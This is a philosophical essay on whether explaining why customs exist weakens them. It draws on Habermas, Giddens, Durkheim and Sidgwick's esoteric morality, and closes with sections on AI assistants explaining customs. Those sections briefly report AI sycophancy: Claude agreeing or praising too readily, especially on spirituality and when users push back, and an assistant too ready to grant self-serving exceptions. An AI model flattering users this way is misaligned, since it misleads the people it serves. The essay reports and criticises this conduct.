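Habermas's main example is the school curriculum. School authorities once merely wrote down a canon that had developed by itself, whereas modern planners assume that schools could teach something else. Suppose a ministry reviews a poem that children have always learned by heart, and keeps it because memorizing verse improves their reading. The children still recite the same lines, but a parent can now ask whether another poem would improve their reading more. Habermas thought city planning had raised similar questions about private land ownership, and marriage law had raised them about sexual taboos.

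The first premise allows for a good deal of explanation. A rabbi who argues with his congregation about what it means to comfort a mourner is interpreting the tradition. Habermas thought that even a critic who rejects part of a tradition can help keep the rest alive. By contrast, a health department that promoted condolence visits to reduce depression would be using the tradition for its own ends. A sociologist's explanation is harder to classify. He wants nothing from the custom, but he describes it from outside, and Habermas thought a tradition could also lose its force when people treat it as an object, as visitors to a museum do.

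### Traditions that people defend with reasons

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), thought that the demand for justification reached almost every part of modern life, whether or not officials planned it. Long practice is a reason to continue a custom in a traditional society but not in a modern one, because people in modern societies keep revising what they do in light of new information. A custom can still survive through habit, or because someone can defend it with knowledge that does not depend on the tradition. Giddens concluded that "justified tradition is tradition in sham clothing", since a custom defended in this way owes its standing to the defense and could lose it as knowledge changes.

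Giddens's conclusion follows only if reasons from outside the tradition replace the tradition's own authority, and they might just add to it. A woman may be able to give a colleague several good reasons for sitting shiva, yet do it because her mother did. Giddens's argument is convincing about what she can say to people who don't share the custom, but less so about her own motive, which she may never discuss.

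Giddens also explained how functional accounts reach the people they describe. Anyone who marries in a Western country knows that divorce is common, and usually has some theory of how families have changed. This knowledge may affect whether a couple marry and what they agree about property. Researchers then study marriages that earlier research helped to shape. The same thing happens on a small scale when a religious guide to condolence visits cites a study of acute grief. Giddens inferred that better knowledge of society does not automatically give people more control over it, since people who learn the findings may change what they do.

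He did not see all this as a loss. In a lecture on tradition in the BBC's *Runaway World* (1999), he said that societies need traditions, which give continuity and form to life. He thought people could and should defend them "in a non-traditional way", by comparing them with other ways of doing things. He defined fundamentalism as refusing to do this and defending tradition in the traditional way, in a world where people ask for reasons.

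### Durkheim's case for explaining the rules

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *Moral Education*, a book of lectures he gave at the Sorbonne in 1902 and 1903, that modern morality needs followers who understand it. In a simple society, he reasoned, days and villages are much alike, so unreflective custom is enough to guide people. In a complex society, circumstances keep changing, so people need intelligence to apply a rule. The rules must also change gradually, which cannot happen if people have absorbed them too deeply to criticize them.

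In a village where everyone lives within a mile, neighbors don't need a theory of what mourning visits are for. If a dead man's friends live in four countries, they have to work out what the custom requires of them, and knowing only its traditional form may not help.

Durkheim thought that rules without authority were useless, and that his own time suffered from a loss of traditional discipline. He admitted that requiring both authority and reflection looked contradictory. Part of his answer was to add a third element to morality, besides discipline and attachment to a group. He called it autonomy, meaning that people understand a moral rule and freely adopt it. If he was right, a school that teaches morality has to explain its rules.

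In his lectures, Durkheim justified discipline by arguing that it benefits the individual as well as society, because people who cannot limit their desires are never satisfied and those who learn to restrain themselves become freer. A pupil who accepted this argument would have a reason to value rules in general, but no reason to keep a particular rule when breaking it looked harmless, which was the difficulty with Hume's knave.

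Giddens and Durkheim agree that people in modern societies have to examine their customs, but they disagree about whether a rule can keep its authority once people have examined it. Durkheim's view that it can is most plausible for rules that almost any society would need, such as those against violence and fraud, because an honest explanation will usually support them. It is less plausible for a ban on eating pork, since an explanation may show that the ban was useful without showing that people still need it.

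### Whether tradition was ever unquestioned

Some critics think that Weber, Habermas and Giddens exaggerate the contrast between past and present. *Detraditionalization* (1996), a collection edited by Paul Heelas, Scott Lash and Paul Morris, includes several writers who hold that people argued over traditions in earlier societies too, and that modern people still maintain old traditions and construct new ones.

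Much of the history of mourning suggests that modern societies were not the first to ask for reasons for their customs. More than two thousand years ago, Mozi attacked long mourning for its economic effects, and Xunzi defended it for its effects on people's feelings and conduct. Giddens allowed for some reflection in premodern civilizations, but thought it was largely limited to reinterpreting and clarifying tradition. Mozi went further by arguing against a traditional practice. Giddens could still reply that only a few people could read, so most mourners in China may never have heard either argument. On this reading, modern societies differ in how many people have to justify their customs and how often.

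Giddens came to emphasize how often people had changed their traditions. In the BBC lecture, he said that all traditions are invented. He repeated the historians' claim that a Lancashire industrialist designed the short kilt in the early eighteenth century so that Highlanders could work in his factory. British officials in India gave Indian soldiers turbans and sashes because they thought Indians ought to look Indian, and some traditions the British invented there continue. The British monarch's Christmas broadcast began only in 1932.

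These cases are awkward for Habermas, since they suggest that people can become attached to a tradition that someone designed for a purpose. He could answer that such efforts fail only when people realize the tradition was designed. But the date of the first Christmas broadcast is public, and many Scots must have worn a kilt to a wedding despite having heard that it is fairly modern. Learning that somebody invented a custom seems to do less harm than these theories imply, at least if the custom requires little of people and doesn't rest on a belief that its origin would contradict.

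The cases are less awkward for Giddens, because for him a tradition can be recent or change over time, as long as its followers do not need to consider the alternatives. A custom may have changed in every generation even though most people in each generation had no sense that they could do otherwise.

### What happens when people stay in school longer

In these theories, people began to ask for reasons at the same time as they became richer, moved to cities, and met neighbors who lived differently. Researchers have studied education and religion to find out whether learning itself weakens observance.

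Devout families may choose different schooling for their children, so comparing educated people with others is not enough to show that education weakens religion. Laws that raise the school-leaving age help because they make some people stay longer for reasons unrelated to their faith. Hungerman (2014), in *The effect of education on religion*, used such laws in Canada and found that an additional year of education made people 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religious tradition later in life. The Economist (2014) reported that the share of Canadians with no religion rose from 4 percent to 16 percent between 1971 and 2001, and that Hungerman reckoned longer schooling explained most of the increase. At 4 points a year, average schooling would have had to rise by more than a year and a half to explain over half of the increase, and by three years to explain all of it. This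 calculation also assumes that a year of school affects everyone as it affects people who stay only because the law requires it.

Mocan and Pogorelova, in *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs*, applied the method to reforms in eleven European countries, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s. Schooling greatly reduced how religious people said they were and how often they attended services and prayed. The Economist reports that each extra year also reduced superstitious practices by 11 percentage points, though two-fifths of respondents still consulted horoscopes.

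Becker, Nagler and Woessmann (2017), in *Education and religious participation*, studied German cities between 1890 and 1930, when the rate at which Protestants took Communion fell by nearly a third. They compared each city with itself over time, after allowing for trends common to all the cities. Cities with more pupils in advanced schools had higher church attendance, but when enrollment grew within a city, attendance later fell. Income and urbanization were not associated with lower attendance in the same way, which is evidence that education was not merely standing in for wealth or city life. But if a city's residents were becoming more liberal, they might have expanded its schools first and stopped going to church later, so the title of the working paper, *Education Promoted Secularization*, claims somewhat more than the comparison can prove.

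### What the schooling studies leave open

None of these studies measured whether people had a custom's function explained to them. A Canadian teenager who had to stay in school for another year probably studied mathematics, history and English rather than what church services do for a congregation. She may have become less religious because she learned some science, met classmates of other faiths, earned more later or married someone less devout. The fall in superstition fits Weber's account best. People who stop carrying a lucky charm have probably stopped believing it works, and are unlikely to have learned its social function.

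The outcomes are also broader than any single custom. Someone who no longer calls himself an Anglican may still attend funerals and take food to the bereaved.

A German reform comes closer, because it changed what schools taught rather than how long pupils stayed. In the 1970s, German states began to end compulsory religious instruction. Students were given a choice instead, according to *The Long Reach of Religious Education*, a summary on a research blog. *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, by Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, compares students before and after the change in states that made it at different times. Those affected by the reform were less religious as adults, prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to be church members.

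Habermas might have predicted this result, since the states had made a fixed part of the curriculum optional. A simpler explanation is that fewer students learned about their religion. Religious instruction teaches pupils the reasons that believers themselves have for their practices, so the study may show that a tradition weakens when schools stop teaching those reasons. The reform did not affect students' ethical values, which Durkheim would have found encouraging, as he thought schools could teach morality without religion.

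A better test would use a reform that, only in some places or years, added lessons on what rituals do for groups and changed nothing else. Researchers could see whether students who took these lessons kept fewer customs than students who spent the same hours on doctrine or an unrelated subject.

### Why the change may be hard to reverse

A society that regrets losing a tradition may try to restore it, and the tradition's usefulness is an obvious reason to do so. The Economist mentions research suggesting that religion makes people happier and can sometimes improve their health and finances too. A man who goes back to his grandfather's church for these benefits has compared churchgoing with other ways of being happy, which his grandfather may never have done. He might leave if he read that joining a choir would do him as much good.

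The evidence used to justify a custom can change. Giddens argued that modern people can never be sure that any given piece of their knowledge won't be revised. If a family starts eating together every Friday because a study found that it helps children at school, a larger study that finds no benefit gives them a reason to stop.

Refusing to give reasons for a custom does not restore the situation in which nobody asked for them. A grandmother who was never asked why she covered the mirrors had nothing to defend, but her grandson, who refuses to answer when asked, has taken a position against people who disagree with him. This is why Giddens regarded fundamentalism as a product of the modern world.

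Williams doubted for similar reasons that people could deliberately recover a lost ethical concept. But these obstacles affect people who remember making the choice more than those who come after them. The children in the family that eats together on Fridays may grow up without hearing about the study, and think of the dinner as what their family does. As adults, they may feel that something is wrong when they eat alone on a Friday. Giddens would say that sooner or later somebody will ask them why. They may have an answer by then, or they may continue the custom without giving one.

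## Whether a custom's function should be kept from those who follow it

If explaining a useful custom would weaken it, anyone who knows its function has a reason to keep quiet. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended a similar kind of secrecy. He was a utilitarian, so he judged acts by their effects on the general happiness. Philosophers call a moral doctrine esoteric if, by its own standards, some people should not learn or believe it.

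### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints the main passage from Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick accepts that people are generally happier if they tell the truth and keep their promises. But someone who considers only consequences will find cases where breaking a rule does more good. Enlightened utilitarians could all know about these exceptions without harm, but in an actual community, announcing an exception might weaken people's morality more than it improved it. So a utilitarian has to consider who will hear his advice or copy his example.

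Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly, and that it may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He knew that most people reject these ideas, and he thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for them to keep doing so. He therefore held that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should "itself be kept comparatively secret". He did publish it, but in a long book on moral theory that few of the people he was worried about were likely to read.

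Suppose a rabbi values the mourning visits only for the comfort they bring. A nurse who has worked all night asks him whether she must visit a widow whose house is full of relatives. On Sidgwick's view, he may tell her privately to go home and sleep. If he announced that nobody needs to visit a full house, some neighbors would misjudge which houses were full, and a few widows would spend the evening alone. By the same reasoning, if most neighbors would visit less reliably once they knew that visits prevent isolation, he should explain this function only to those who would keep visiting as before.

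### Four ways of withholding

The debate about esoteric morality tends not to distinguish between several things the rabbi might do. He could lie about the function, for instance by telling the congregation that visits help only the dead. He could hide it by keeping Fishbane's article out of the synagogue library. He could choose not to volunteer it but leave people free to find out. He also has to decide how to answer if somebody asks.

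Sidgwick himself would not profess a belief he lacked, but he was willing to stay silent about his doubts. Fellows of his college had to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he resigned his fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer do this in good conscience. The next year he published a pamphlet urging preachers to be as sincere and exact as scientists. He told his sister he wanted to "liberate my soul, and then ever after hold my peace". He then stopped criticizing the church openly, apparently because he had decided that further attacks would not make people happier.

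### Government House

Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because he thought it suited officials who govern people by a theory they keep secret from those people. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick but think this objection has some force. They imagine colonial administrators who can discuss their plans with one another and with the imperial government, but not with the people affected. Such officials will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best.

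A congregation faces a smaller version of this risk. A rabbi might decide that mourners should not learn how much the daily quorum depends on them, believing that this protects their comfort. But he works for the synagogue, which needs the quorum. If he never discusses the decision with the mourners, they cannot point out his conflict of interest.

Williams also held, more generally, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* that social relations should not essentially depend on people's ignorance or misunderstanding of them. He distinguished this standard from a demand that people make everything behind their relations explicit, which he thought absurd. The story about a spirit in the well fails the standard because it keeps children safe only while they misunderstand it. Mourning visits fail only if they would stop working once neighbors knew their function. They would then fail even in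 a village where nobody had withheld the function because nobody had worked it out. If the visits would still work once neighbors knew, they do not depend on the rabbi's silence, and Williams's standard gives him no reason to break it.

This standard need not conflict with Williams's view that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. People in his hypertraditional society keep their knowledge only while they do not reflect, so it apparently depends on their ignorance, but they can leave a question unasked without believing a false answer to it. On the view Williams preferred, their judgments do not imply that their way of life is better than others, so they are not mistaken about that. This changes if someone works out a custom's function and deliberately hides it from the rest, because that person is then partly responsible for their not reflecting. Williams also expected attempts to protect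 confidence by suppressing argument to fail. He could therefore regret what people lose by reflecting and still oppose preventing them from doing so, but he would have to accept the loss of some useful customs.

### The publicity requirement

Elster thought a secret plan to educate jurors would violate the publicity requirement, which goes back to Kant. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant tested a maxim, the principle someone acts on, by asking whether that person could make it public without defeating their own purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this test applies specifically to political maxims, and passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a maxim to be right.

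The same test can be applied to a rabbi's policies, though he is not a government. Denying that the visits benefit the living, so that people keep visiting for the sake of the dead, fails because he could not announce that he was doing it. Removing books that explain the visits also fails, because people who heard of the policy would look for the books elsewhere. Not volunteering the explanation passes, because he could say that he does not discuss sociology in sermons and that anyone who is curious may come and ask.

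*Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston, 2013) quotes John Rawls's version of the condition from *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's condition concerns the principles that people would choose for their society. When choosing, they must assume that everyone will know the principles as well as if they had all agreed to them. Everyone following a principle is not enough, because people could do this without its being widely known that they do.

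The rule that neighbors should visit mourners easily meets this condition. Whether the rabbi must also make the function public seems to depend on why he upholds the rule. If he believes that neighbors owe the visit, and says so, he has given his justification, even if he leaves out a benefit he has read about. If he no longer believes this and supports the custom only for its effects, but still tells people that they owe the visit, he is keeping his real justification secret.

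### Cases in which secrecy seems right

De Lazari-Radek and Singer support each part of Sidgwick's view with a case. In one, people ought to give the poor everything they can spare, but asking for this much would raise less than asking for a tenth of their income. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, should then promote the lower figure and give more herself. If a friend who could meet the higher standard asks her privately, she should tell him the truth. In another case, a general spares a deserter who has two small children, and has the records destroyed because other soldiers might desert if they knew. The most extreme case is a surgeon who could kill one patient and use his organs to save four. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this would be right if the secret were perfectly safe, but they think that in reality it is probably better to tell doctors, even privately,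 never to consider it.

These cases support different kinds of withholding. The general hides what he has done. The woman who asks for a tenth mostly leaves something out, though she comes close to lying if she says a tenth is all morality requires. A person could approve of both and still think the rabbi should not lie about the visits.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also think consequentialists should usually be open, because people need a shared moral code and have to be able to trust one another. They argue that secrecy prevents useful criticism, and that elites easily find justifications for their own privileges. Children have to learn moral rules in public, and most people would prefer not to be deceived.

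Some of these reasons count much more heavily against lying than against silence. Suppose that keeping the function quiet prevents 10 units of harm, but only while nobody finds out. If people discovered that the rabbi had lied, the loss of trust would do 50 units of harm, so lying is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. If he had merely not mentioned the function, discovery might do 5 units of harm, and silence would be worthwhile up to a chance of two in three. For mourning visits, discovery is nearly certain because Chabad has published the function in a guide on a public website, so even a consequentialist who feared the effects of explaining it would gain little by withholding it.

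The philosopher Brad Hooker rejected Sidgwick's proposal as paternalistic and duplicitous, even if it produced the most good. In Hooker's theory, an act is right if it is allowed by the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that this code also includes a rule to prevent disasters. They imagine an army whose soldiers can follow only a simple rule, to stand their ground until ordered to retreat. One soldier, however, can judge when resistance is useless, and he escapes while the others probably die. A television reporter asks him why he ran. If he says he was following the rule about disasters, he may destroy the army's discipline and cause another disaster, so Hooker's own code might require him to lie.

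Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010) with a version of the publicity requirement on which moral rules must also be suitable for justifying one's behavior to others. If people judge everything, including blame and punishment, by its consequences, they may have to blame or even punish someone for doing the right thing. The rabbi would have to think that the nurse was right to go home and that her neighbors should perhaps reproach her for it. She could not defend herself by repeating his advice, because it was secret. This is not contradictory, but it puts her in a bad position. Hooker's point is a stronger objection to secret exceptions than to secret functions, because a neighbor who has never heard of the function can still justify her visit by saying that she owed it.

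### Whether every theory is partly esoteric

Eggleston thinks philosophers should not reject a moral theory just because it might require keeping itself secret. He distinguishes three versions of the publicity requirement. The weakest rules out theories that could ever require everyone to stop accepting them. A stronger one rules out theories that could require this of even some people. Rawls's version, the strongest, also requires people to acknowledge the theory publicly to one another. Eggleston calls theories that fail the weakest version self-effacing. Queloz uses the term in a different sense, and people can know about the functions he calls self-effacing without harm.

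Eggleston's main argument is that almost every theory fails even the weakest version. Suppose a theory requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so without great sacrifice. If someone can prevent a disaster only by an act that will also make everyone stop accepting the theory, the theory requires her to do it. Kant's theory faces a similar problem if a person must either lie or cause all rational beings to abandon it. A theory can avoid this problem only by putting its own continued acceptance above everything else, including innocent lives, which Eggleston considers unreasonable.

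The argument requires only that such a case be possible, and Eggleston admits that real ones are unlikely. He also allows that a publicity requirement limited to actual circumstances might help in comparing theories. Someone who believes that neighbors owe mourners a visit may have to let her town forget this duty if nothing else will stop an epidemic. But that example has little bearing on whether a rabbi should hide the visits' function in an ordinary week. It shows only that the case against hiding it cannot rest on a rule without exceptions.

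### Asking the people who bear the burdens

Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, agrees that the usual objections fail, because calling secrecy deceptive or elitist will not persuade a consequentialist who thinks deception is sometimes right. His own objection is that a theorist who does not consult the people who will live under his theory lacks evidence he needs to justify it. Any moral theory imposes burdens and benefits, and nobody can judge whether these are justified without consulting those who experience them. He cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that people without children cannot fully know what being a parent is like.

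This argument is strong for mourning visits. Only the widow knows whether a week of visitors comforts or exhausts her. A rabbi who promoted the custom to help mourners, without asking them, could easily be wrong about whether it helps.

The rabbi could, however, ask the widow how the visits felt without telling her what he thinks they are for. Cholbi replies that once the rabbi relies on her judgment about the burdens, he can ignore her judgment about the rest only by calling it unreasonable. This does not follow, because he may respect her judgment and still fear that the explanation would spoil the comfort. Doctors who run a drug trial rely on patients' reports without telling them which pill they took. But those patients agreed beforehand not to know, and nobody has asked the widow whether she would agree to that.

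Cholbi also distinguishes esoteric theories from indirect ones, which everyone may know but people do not always use when deciding what to do. In reply to Eggleston, he says that people who all accept a theory could agree, on the basis of that theory, that some of them should not use it to deliberate in an emergency. He compares this to a constitution that lets a leader suspend some of its provisions in a crisis. Neighbors could likewise all know that the visits relieve isolation, and agree not to ask each time whether a particular widow is isolated. If they could keep to this, the agreement would protect the custom against convenient exceptions, and the rabbi would not need to hide the custom's function.

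Cholbi's argument can also count against keeping a custom's function secret, depending on whom the function benefits. If elders taught deference to keep the land, the young cannot properly judge whether the burden is acceptable until somebody tells them why it was taught. A visitor who does not know that his visits relieve loneliness has less reason to complain, because the benefit goes to the person he meant to honor.

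### Public officials

Kogelmann (2021), in *Government House Moral Theory*, examines the claim that officials may never hide the moral theories behind their policies. Such a ban would stop a utilitarian official from presenting a policy as if it rested on some other theory. Kogelmann finds that supporters of the ban have given few arguments for it, and he tries to construct some from Williams's work. He concludes that none succeeds.

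Suppose a health department promotes condolence visits in order to reduce depression, but its leaflets describe them only as a sacred duty. If Kogelmann is right, Williams's arguments do not show that every such campaign is wrong. A particular campaign could still be wrong, for instance if it misled people about how the department was spending their taxes. It could also backfire in the way Habermas described if people learned of the plan. Kogelmann's conclusion gives a rabbi little help, because showing that false rationales are not always wrong does not give anyone a reason to offer one.

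### When somebody asks

How a rabbi should answer a question about a custom depends partly on what the person wants to know. If a woman asks why people visit mourners, he can honestly say that they owe it to the family, provided he believes this. But that answer would be evasive if she asked what the visits do for the mourner.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention the Catholic doctrine of mental reservation, which permits some misleading answers. It allows a nurse to tell a feverish patient that his temperature is normal, while silently adding that it is normal for someone in his condition. The patient still forms a false belief, as the nurse intended. If the rabbi answers in this way, most of the objections to lying apply to him too, even if his words are literally true.

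He could instead tell the woman that he would rather not discuss it. She would then know that there is something to find out, and could ask somebody else. Refusing is harder to defend if nobody else knows, or if she needs the answer to decide whether to accept a burden. It may also do little to protect the custom, because someone who asks what the visits do has already begun to think about their effects, and without an answer she may settle on a worse explanation of her own. If he answers, he can also tell her that neighbors come when the house is full, and why he thinks they should.

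## Whether AI assistants should explain the functions of customs

A woman who wants to know why people visit mourners can now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT instead of a rabbi. Unlike the rabbi, the assistant does not depend on the visits to gather a quorum for prayer. Its developer has to decide how it should answer, and that decision affects people in thousands of communities. The worry that such explanations could undermine customs has four premises.

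1. Many people ask AI assistants about customs.
2. The assistants tend to answer with functions rather than participants' reasons.
3. Such answers change why people observe the custom.
4. A few systems answer for many communities, so the change is large and much the same everywhere.

If all four are true, AI assistants are simultaneously changing people's reasons for keeping many customs. This would be a loss only if people kept the customs less reliably for the new reasons than for the old ones.

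### How many people ask

In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (*Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 2026), 44 percent of American adults said they had used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini and 6 percent Claude. Far fewer seem to ask about customs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes a sample of a million conversations and finds that roughly 6 percent sought personal guidance. Of these, 76 percent concerned health, careers, relationships and money. The rest, less than 1.5 percent of all conversations, covered spirituality, ethics and three other subjects. But Anthropic did not count requests for information, so a question like "Why do Jews visit mourners?" would not appear in these figures. Barna's *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly* reports that practicing Christians in the United States mostly use AI for everyday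 tasks, and that questions about scripture or spiritual guidance rank much lower.

Specialized assistants get more questions of this kind. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Ansari*, describe an assistant for questions about Islam that had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. They sorted a random sample of 10,000 by hand and found about as many questions about what to do as about what Islam teaches. People asked, for example, about anesthesia during a fast or whether they could eat food from a shared platter. An assistant can answer such questions without explaining the rule's function. Many people do ask about customs, but a good share of them are not asking what the customs are for.

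### What the assistants answer

Several recent audits are relevant to the second premise, but they examined how models give advice or phrase their answers, not whether models explain customs by their functions.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, gave 27 models 150 questions that did not mention religion but with which religion might have helped, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. Only about 8 percent of answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, which was enough for full credit. This figure exaggerates how rarely models mention religion in general, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept those with the largest gap between the models' answers and what 1,125 surveyed Americans expected. The paper is also inconsistent about grief, listing it in one place among the topics on which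 models mentioned religion more often and in another among those on which they mentioned it least.

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen et al., 2026) tested five models on 555 dilemmas drawn from the texts of eight traditions, one of them secular. When users did not state their faith, the models presented rulings as options and treated guilt as something to relieve, which the paper calls a "secular therapeutic default". One user planned to miss the Friday congregational prayer because of a weekly work meeting. The model Inkling correctly explained that the prayer was an obligation, but then described missing it as "a strategic choice".

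Advising someone is different from explaining a custom, but a model that treats well-being as the point of a practice will probably explain mourning visits by their effect on the mourner. The audit also suggests that models have information about participants' reasons but leave it out of their answers. On a scale from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (faithful to it), answers to Catholic and Sunni dilemmas averaged −0.03. The average rose to +0.40 with one added line saying that the user practiced the faith, and to +0.71 with a one-page guide to the faith as well. Two AI judges, one of which was also a tested model, assigned these scores. The researchers based their description of the models' default on a sample of failures that they read but did not code systematically.

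Functional explanations usually come from outsiders, so it may also matter whether a model speaks as an insider or an outsider. *InsideOut* (2025) defines insider-outsider bias as an unfair tendency to adopt the perspectives of certain cultures by default. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' answers to 376,000 questions from Reddit communities associated with seven countries. The models differed in how often they spoke as insiders. Ministral did so most often, and it also generalized most about groups of people. If an assistant explained a majority's customs as an insider and a minority's as an outsider, the minority would hear more about what its customs are for.

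### Whether the answers change anyone

Many people are willing to trust what an assistant tells them. Barna found that 30 percent of American adults consider spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to follow an AI's guidance even when the stakes were high. But Anthropic also notes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked otherwise.

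Some people already use a custom for its function. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) describes people in China who ask language models to tell their fortunes. Interviewees often said they did it because they were anxious, and used it as a free way to manage stress. Yet according to the paper, divination serves its psychological and social functions only if people have some faith in what it reveals. An assistant would tell these users nothing new by saying that fortune-telling relieves anxiety, but it might spoil the relief by saying that fortune-telling cannot reveal anything.

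An assistant usually talks to one person at a time, which limits some kinds of harm. A neighbor who hears an explanation from an assistant does not know whether the widow has heard it too, so neither has much reason to see his visit differently. That could change if people began to assume that everyone had asked the same assistant.

### How large and uniform the change would be

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT models have 77 percent of the worldwide market for assistants. But different models give different answers. The researchers told twenty models that a user had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn to another, using every ordered pair of fourteen religious and nonreligious identities. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion, most others tended to encourage it, and the models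 favored different religions. Wingate and colleagues found that most models were similar in how rarely they mentioned religion, so assistants may differ less in what they omit than in what they recommend.

Even if a few systems dominate, the change would be large only if the other premises also held to a considerable degree. Suppose that 44 percent of a community use an assistant, that one in ten of those users asks each year why people keep a certain custom, that half of the answers give only its function, and that one in ten people who receive such an answer becomes less reliable. That would affect 0.22 percent of the community each year (0.44 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0022), or about 5.5 percent over twenty-five years if they are different people each time. Only the 44 percent figure comes from a survey. A custom could probably survive a loss of this size, unless the people affected were those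 who organized everyone else.

### Objections to the worry

People could read about the functions of customs long before they could ask an AI assistant. Anthropologists have published such explanations for more than a century, teachers repeat them, and anyone who looks up how to visit a mourner can find one in Chabad's guide. If these explanations have not stopped people from visiting mourners, it is not obvious why an assistant's would.

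Unlike a book, an AI assistant can give people advice about their own situation while they are deciding what to do. A tired man cannot learn from a book about mourning customs whether the widow across the street needs him tonight. If he tells an assistant that her house is crowded, it can consider the function of the visits and work out an exception for him. Like Solomon, he has an interest in the exception, and the assistant may be too ready to agree with him. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, in 9 percent of conversations about personal guidance but in 38 percent of those about spirituality. Across all subjects, the rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they did not. Anthropic reports that newer models did better in its tests.

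A second objection is that people who ask what a custom is for have often already begun to reflect on it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which people describe using AI to think through moral dilemmas, spiritual questions and the purpose of their lives. Withholding an explanation from such people would not make them unreflective again. This objection does not apply to a man who asks only what to say when he arrives at the house. An assistant does not need to tell him what the visits are for.

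Assistants can also give participants' reasons for a custom along with its functions. The large effect of one added line in Kadous and colleagues' tests suggests that models could do this now. But most users won't think to state their faith when they ask about a custom, so a company that wants assistants to include these reasons has to make that the default.

### Why an assistant should sometimes explain

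An explanation can protect a useful custom from a careless reformer. Suppose a synagogue's board wants to replace daily prayers at the mourner's house with a weekly video call, since most members find the trip inconvenient. If a board member asks an assistant what the prayers do, it should tell him that they bring people to the house every day and let the mourner recite the Kaddish among others. The board may still choose the call, but it will know what it is giving up. An assistant that spoke only of sacred duty might not persuade members who no longer felt bound by it.

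An explanation can also expose a harmful custom. Suppose a widow's in-laws tell her that custom requires her to hand over her husband's farm, out of respect for his ancestors, and she asks an assistant why families do this. If historians have good evidence that the rule lasted because it kept land with the husband's male relatives, she needs to know that. Withholding this would help her in-laws, who probably understand the rule's function very well. A company still takes sides if it tells its assistant never to discuss functions, because the people a custom burdens are often the ones who have not been able to find out what it is for.

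### A fluent answer may be a guess

These benefits depend on the explanation being true, and an assistant can sound just as sure when it is wrong. Kadous and colleagues report that, as recently as mid-2025, ChatGPT told users that washing the knees was a preferred step in the Muslim ablution before prayer. No verse of the Qur'an, saying of the Prophet or school of Islamic law mentions it. In a test of Islamic legal reasoning that they report, GPT-5 answered 68 percent of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66 percent. Newer models may do better, but explanations of a custom's function are harder to check than legal answers, which can be compared with texts.

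Claims about a custom's function are hard to check, because there may be no evidence of how the custom's effects kept it going. A language model can still write a plausible paragraph about social cohesion for almost any custom. A wrong guess from a widely used model may mislead many more people than a rabbi's wrong guess to one congregation, because the model may repeat it to everyone who asks.

An answer may also be true but leave out most of what the custom does. The visits comfort the bereaved, but they also honor the dead, supply a quorum and teach children how to behave around grief. Someone who reads two sentences about loneliness may stop looking for other functions, like the students in the wheel experiment who inherited a one-sided theory.

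Ansari reduces the risk of inventing rules by searching the Qur'an, collections of the Prophet's sayings and a legal encyclopedia, and citing what it finds. This method works less well for explaining functions, because there is no comparable body of accepted texts on what customs do for groups. An assistant could still say whose explanation it is giving and what evidence that person had, such as Fishbane's two years in one synagogue.

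### When an unspoken norm becomes a rule

Putting a norm into words, even accurately, may change it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which have no standard wording even though people agree about what breaks them. The paper's example of an implicit norm is how close to stand in conversation. People may also not know why they follow or enforce an implicit norm.

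Mourning visits depend on many unstated norms. Regular visitors can tell when to leave, for example, though they might find it hard to say how. If an assistant tells thousands of newcomers that a visit should last twenty minutes, some will leave just as a widow has begun to talk about her husband. The advice may be right on average, but visitors who follow it rely on a number instead of paying attention to her, and others may start to judge visitors by that number.

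The theory also suggests how stating a custom's function could affect behavior. Leibo and colleagues model a person as predicting what someone like her would do in her situation, given what she has in mind. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, so she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend asked her to save the apple, she will probably eat the banana. A man who passes a crowded house may be more likely to walk on if he is thinking that the visits prevent loneliness. In the model, people who recall something often enough come to act on it without having to recall it. Hearing a function once should therefore affect someone's behavior less than hearing it repeatedly.

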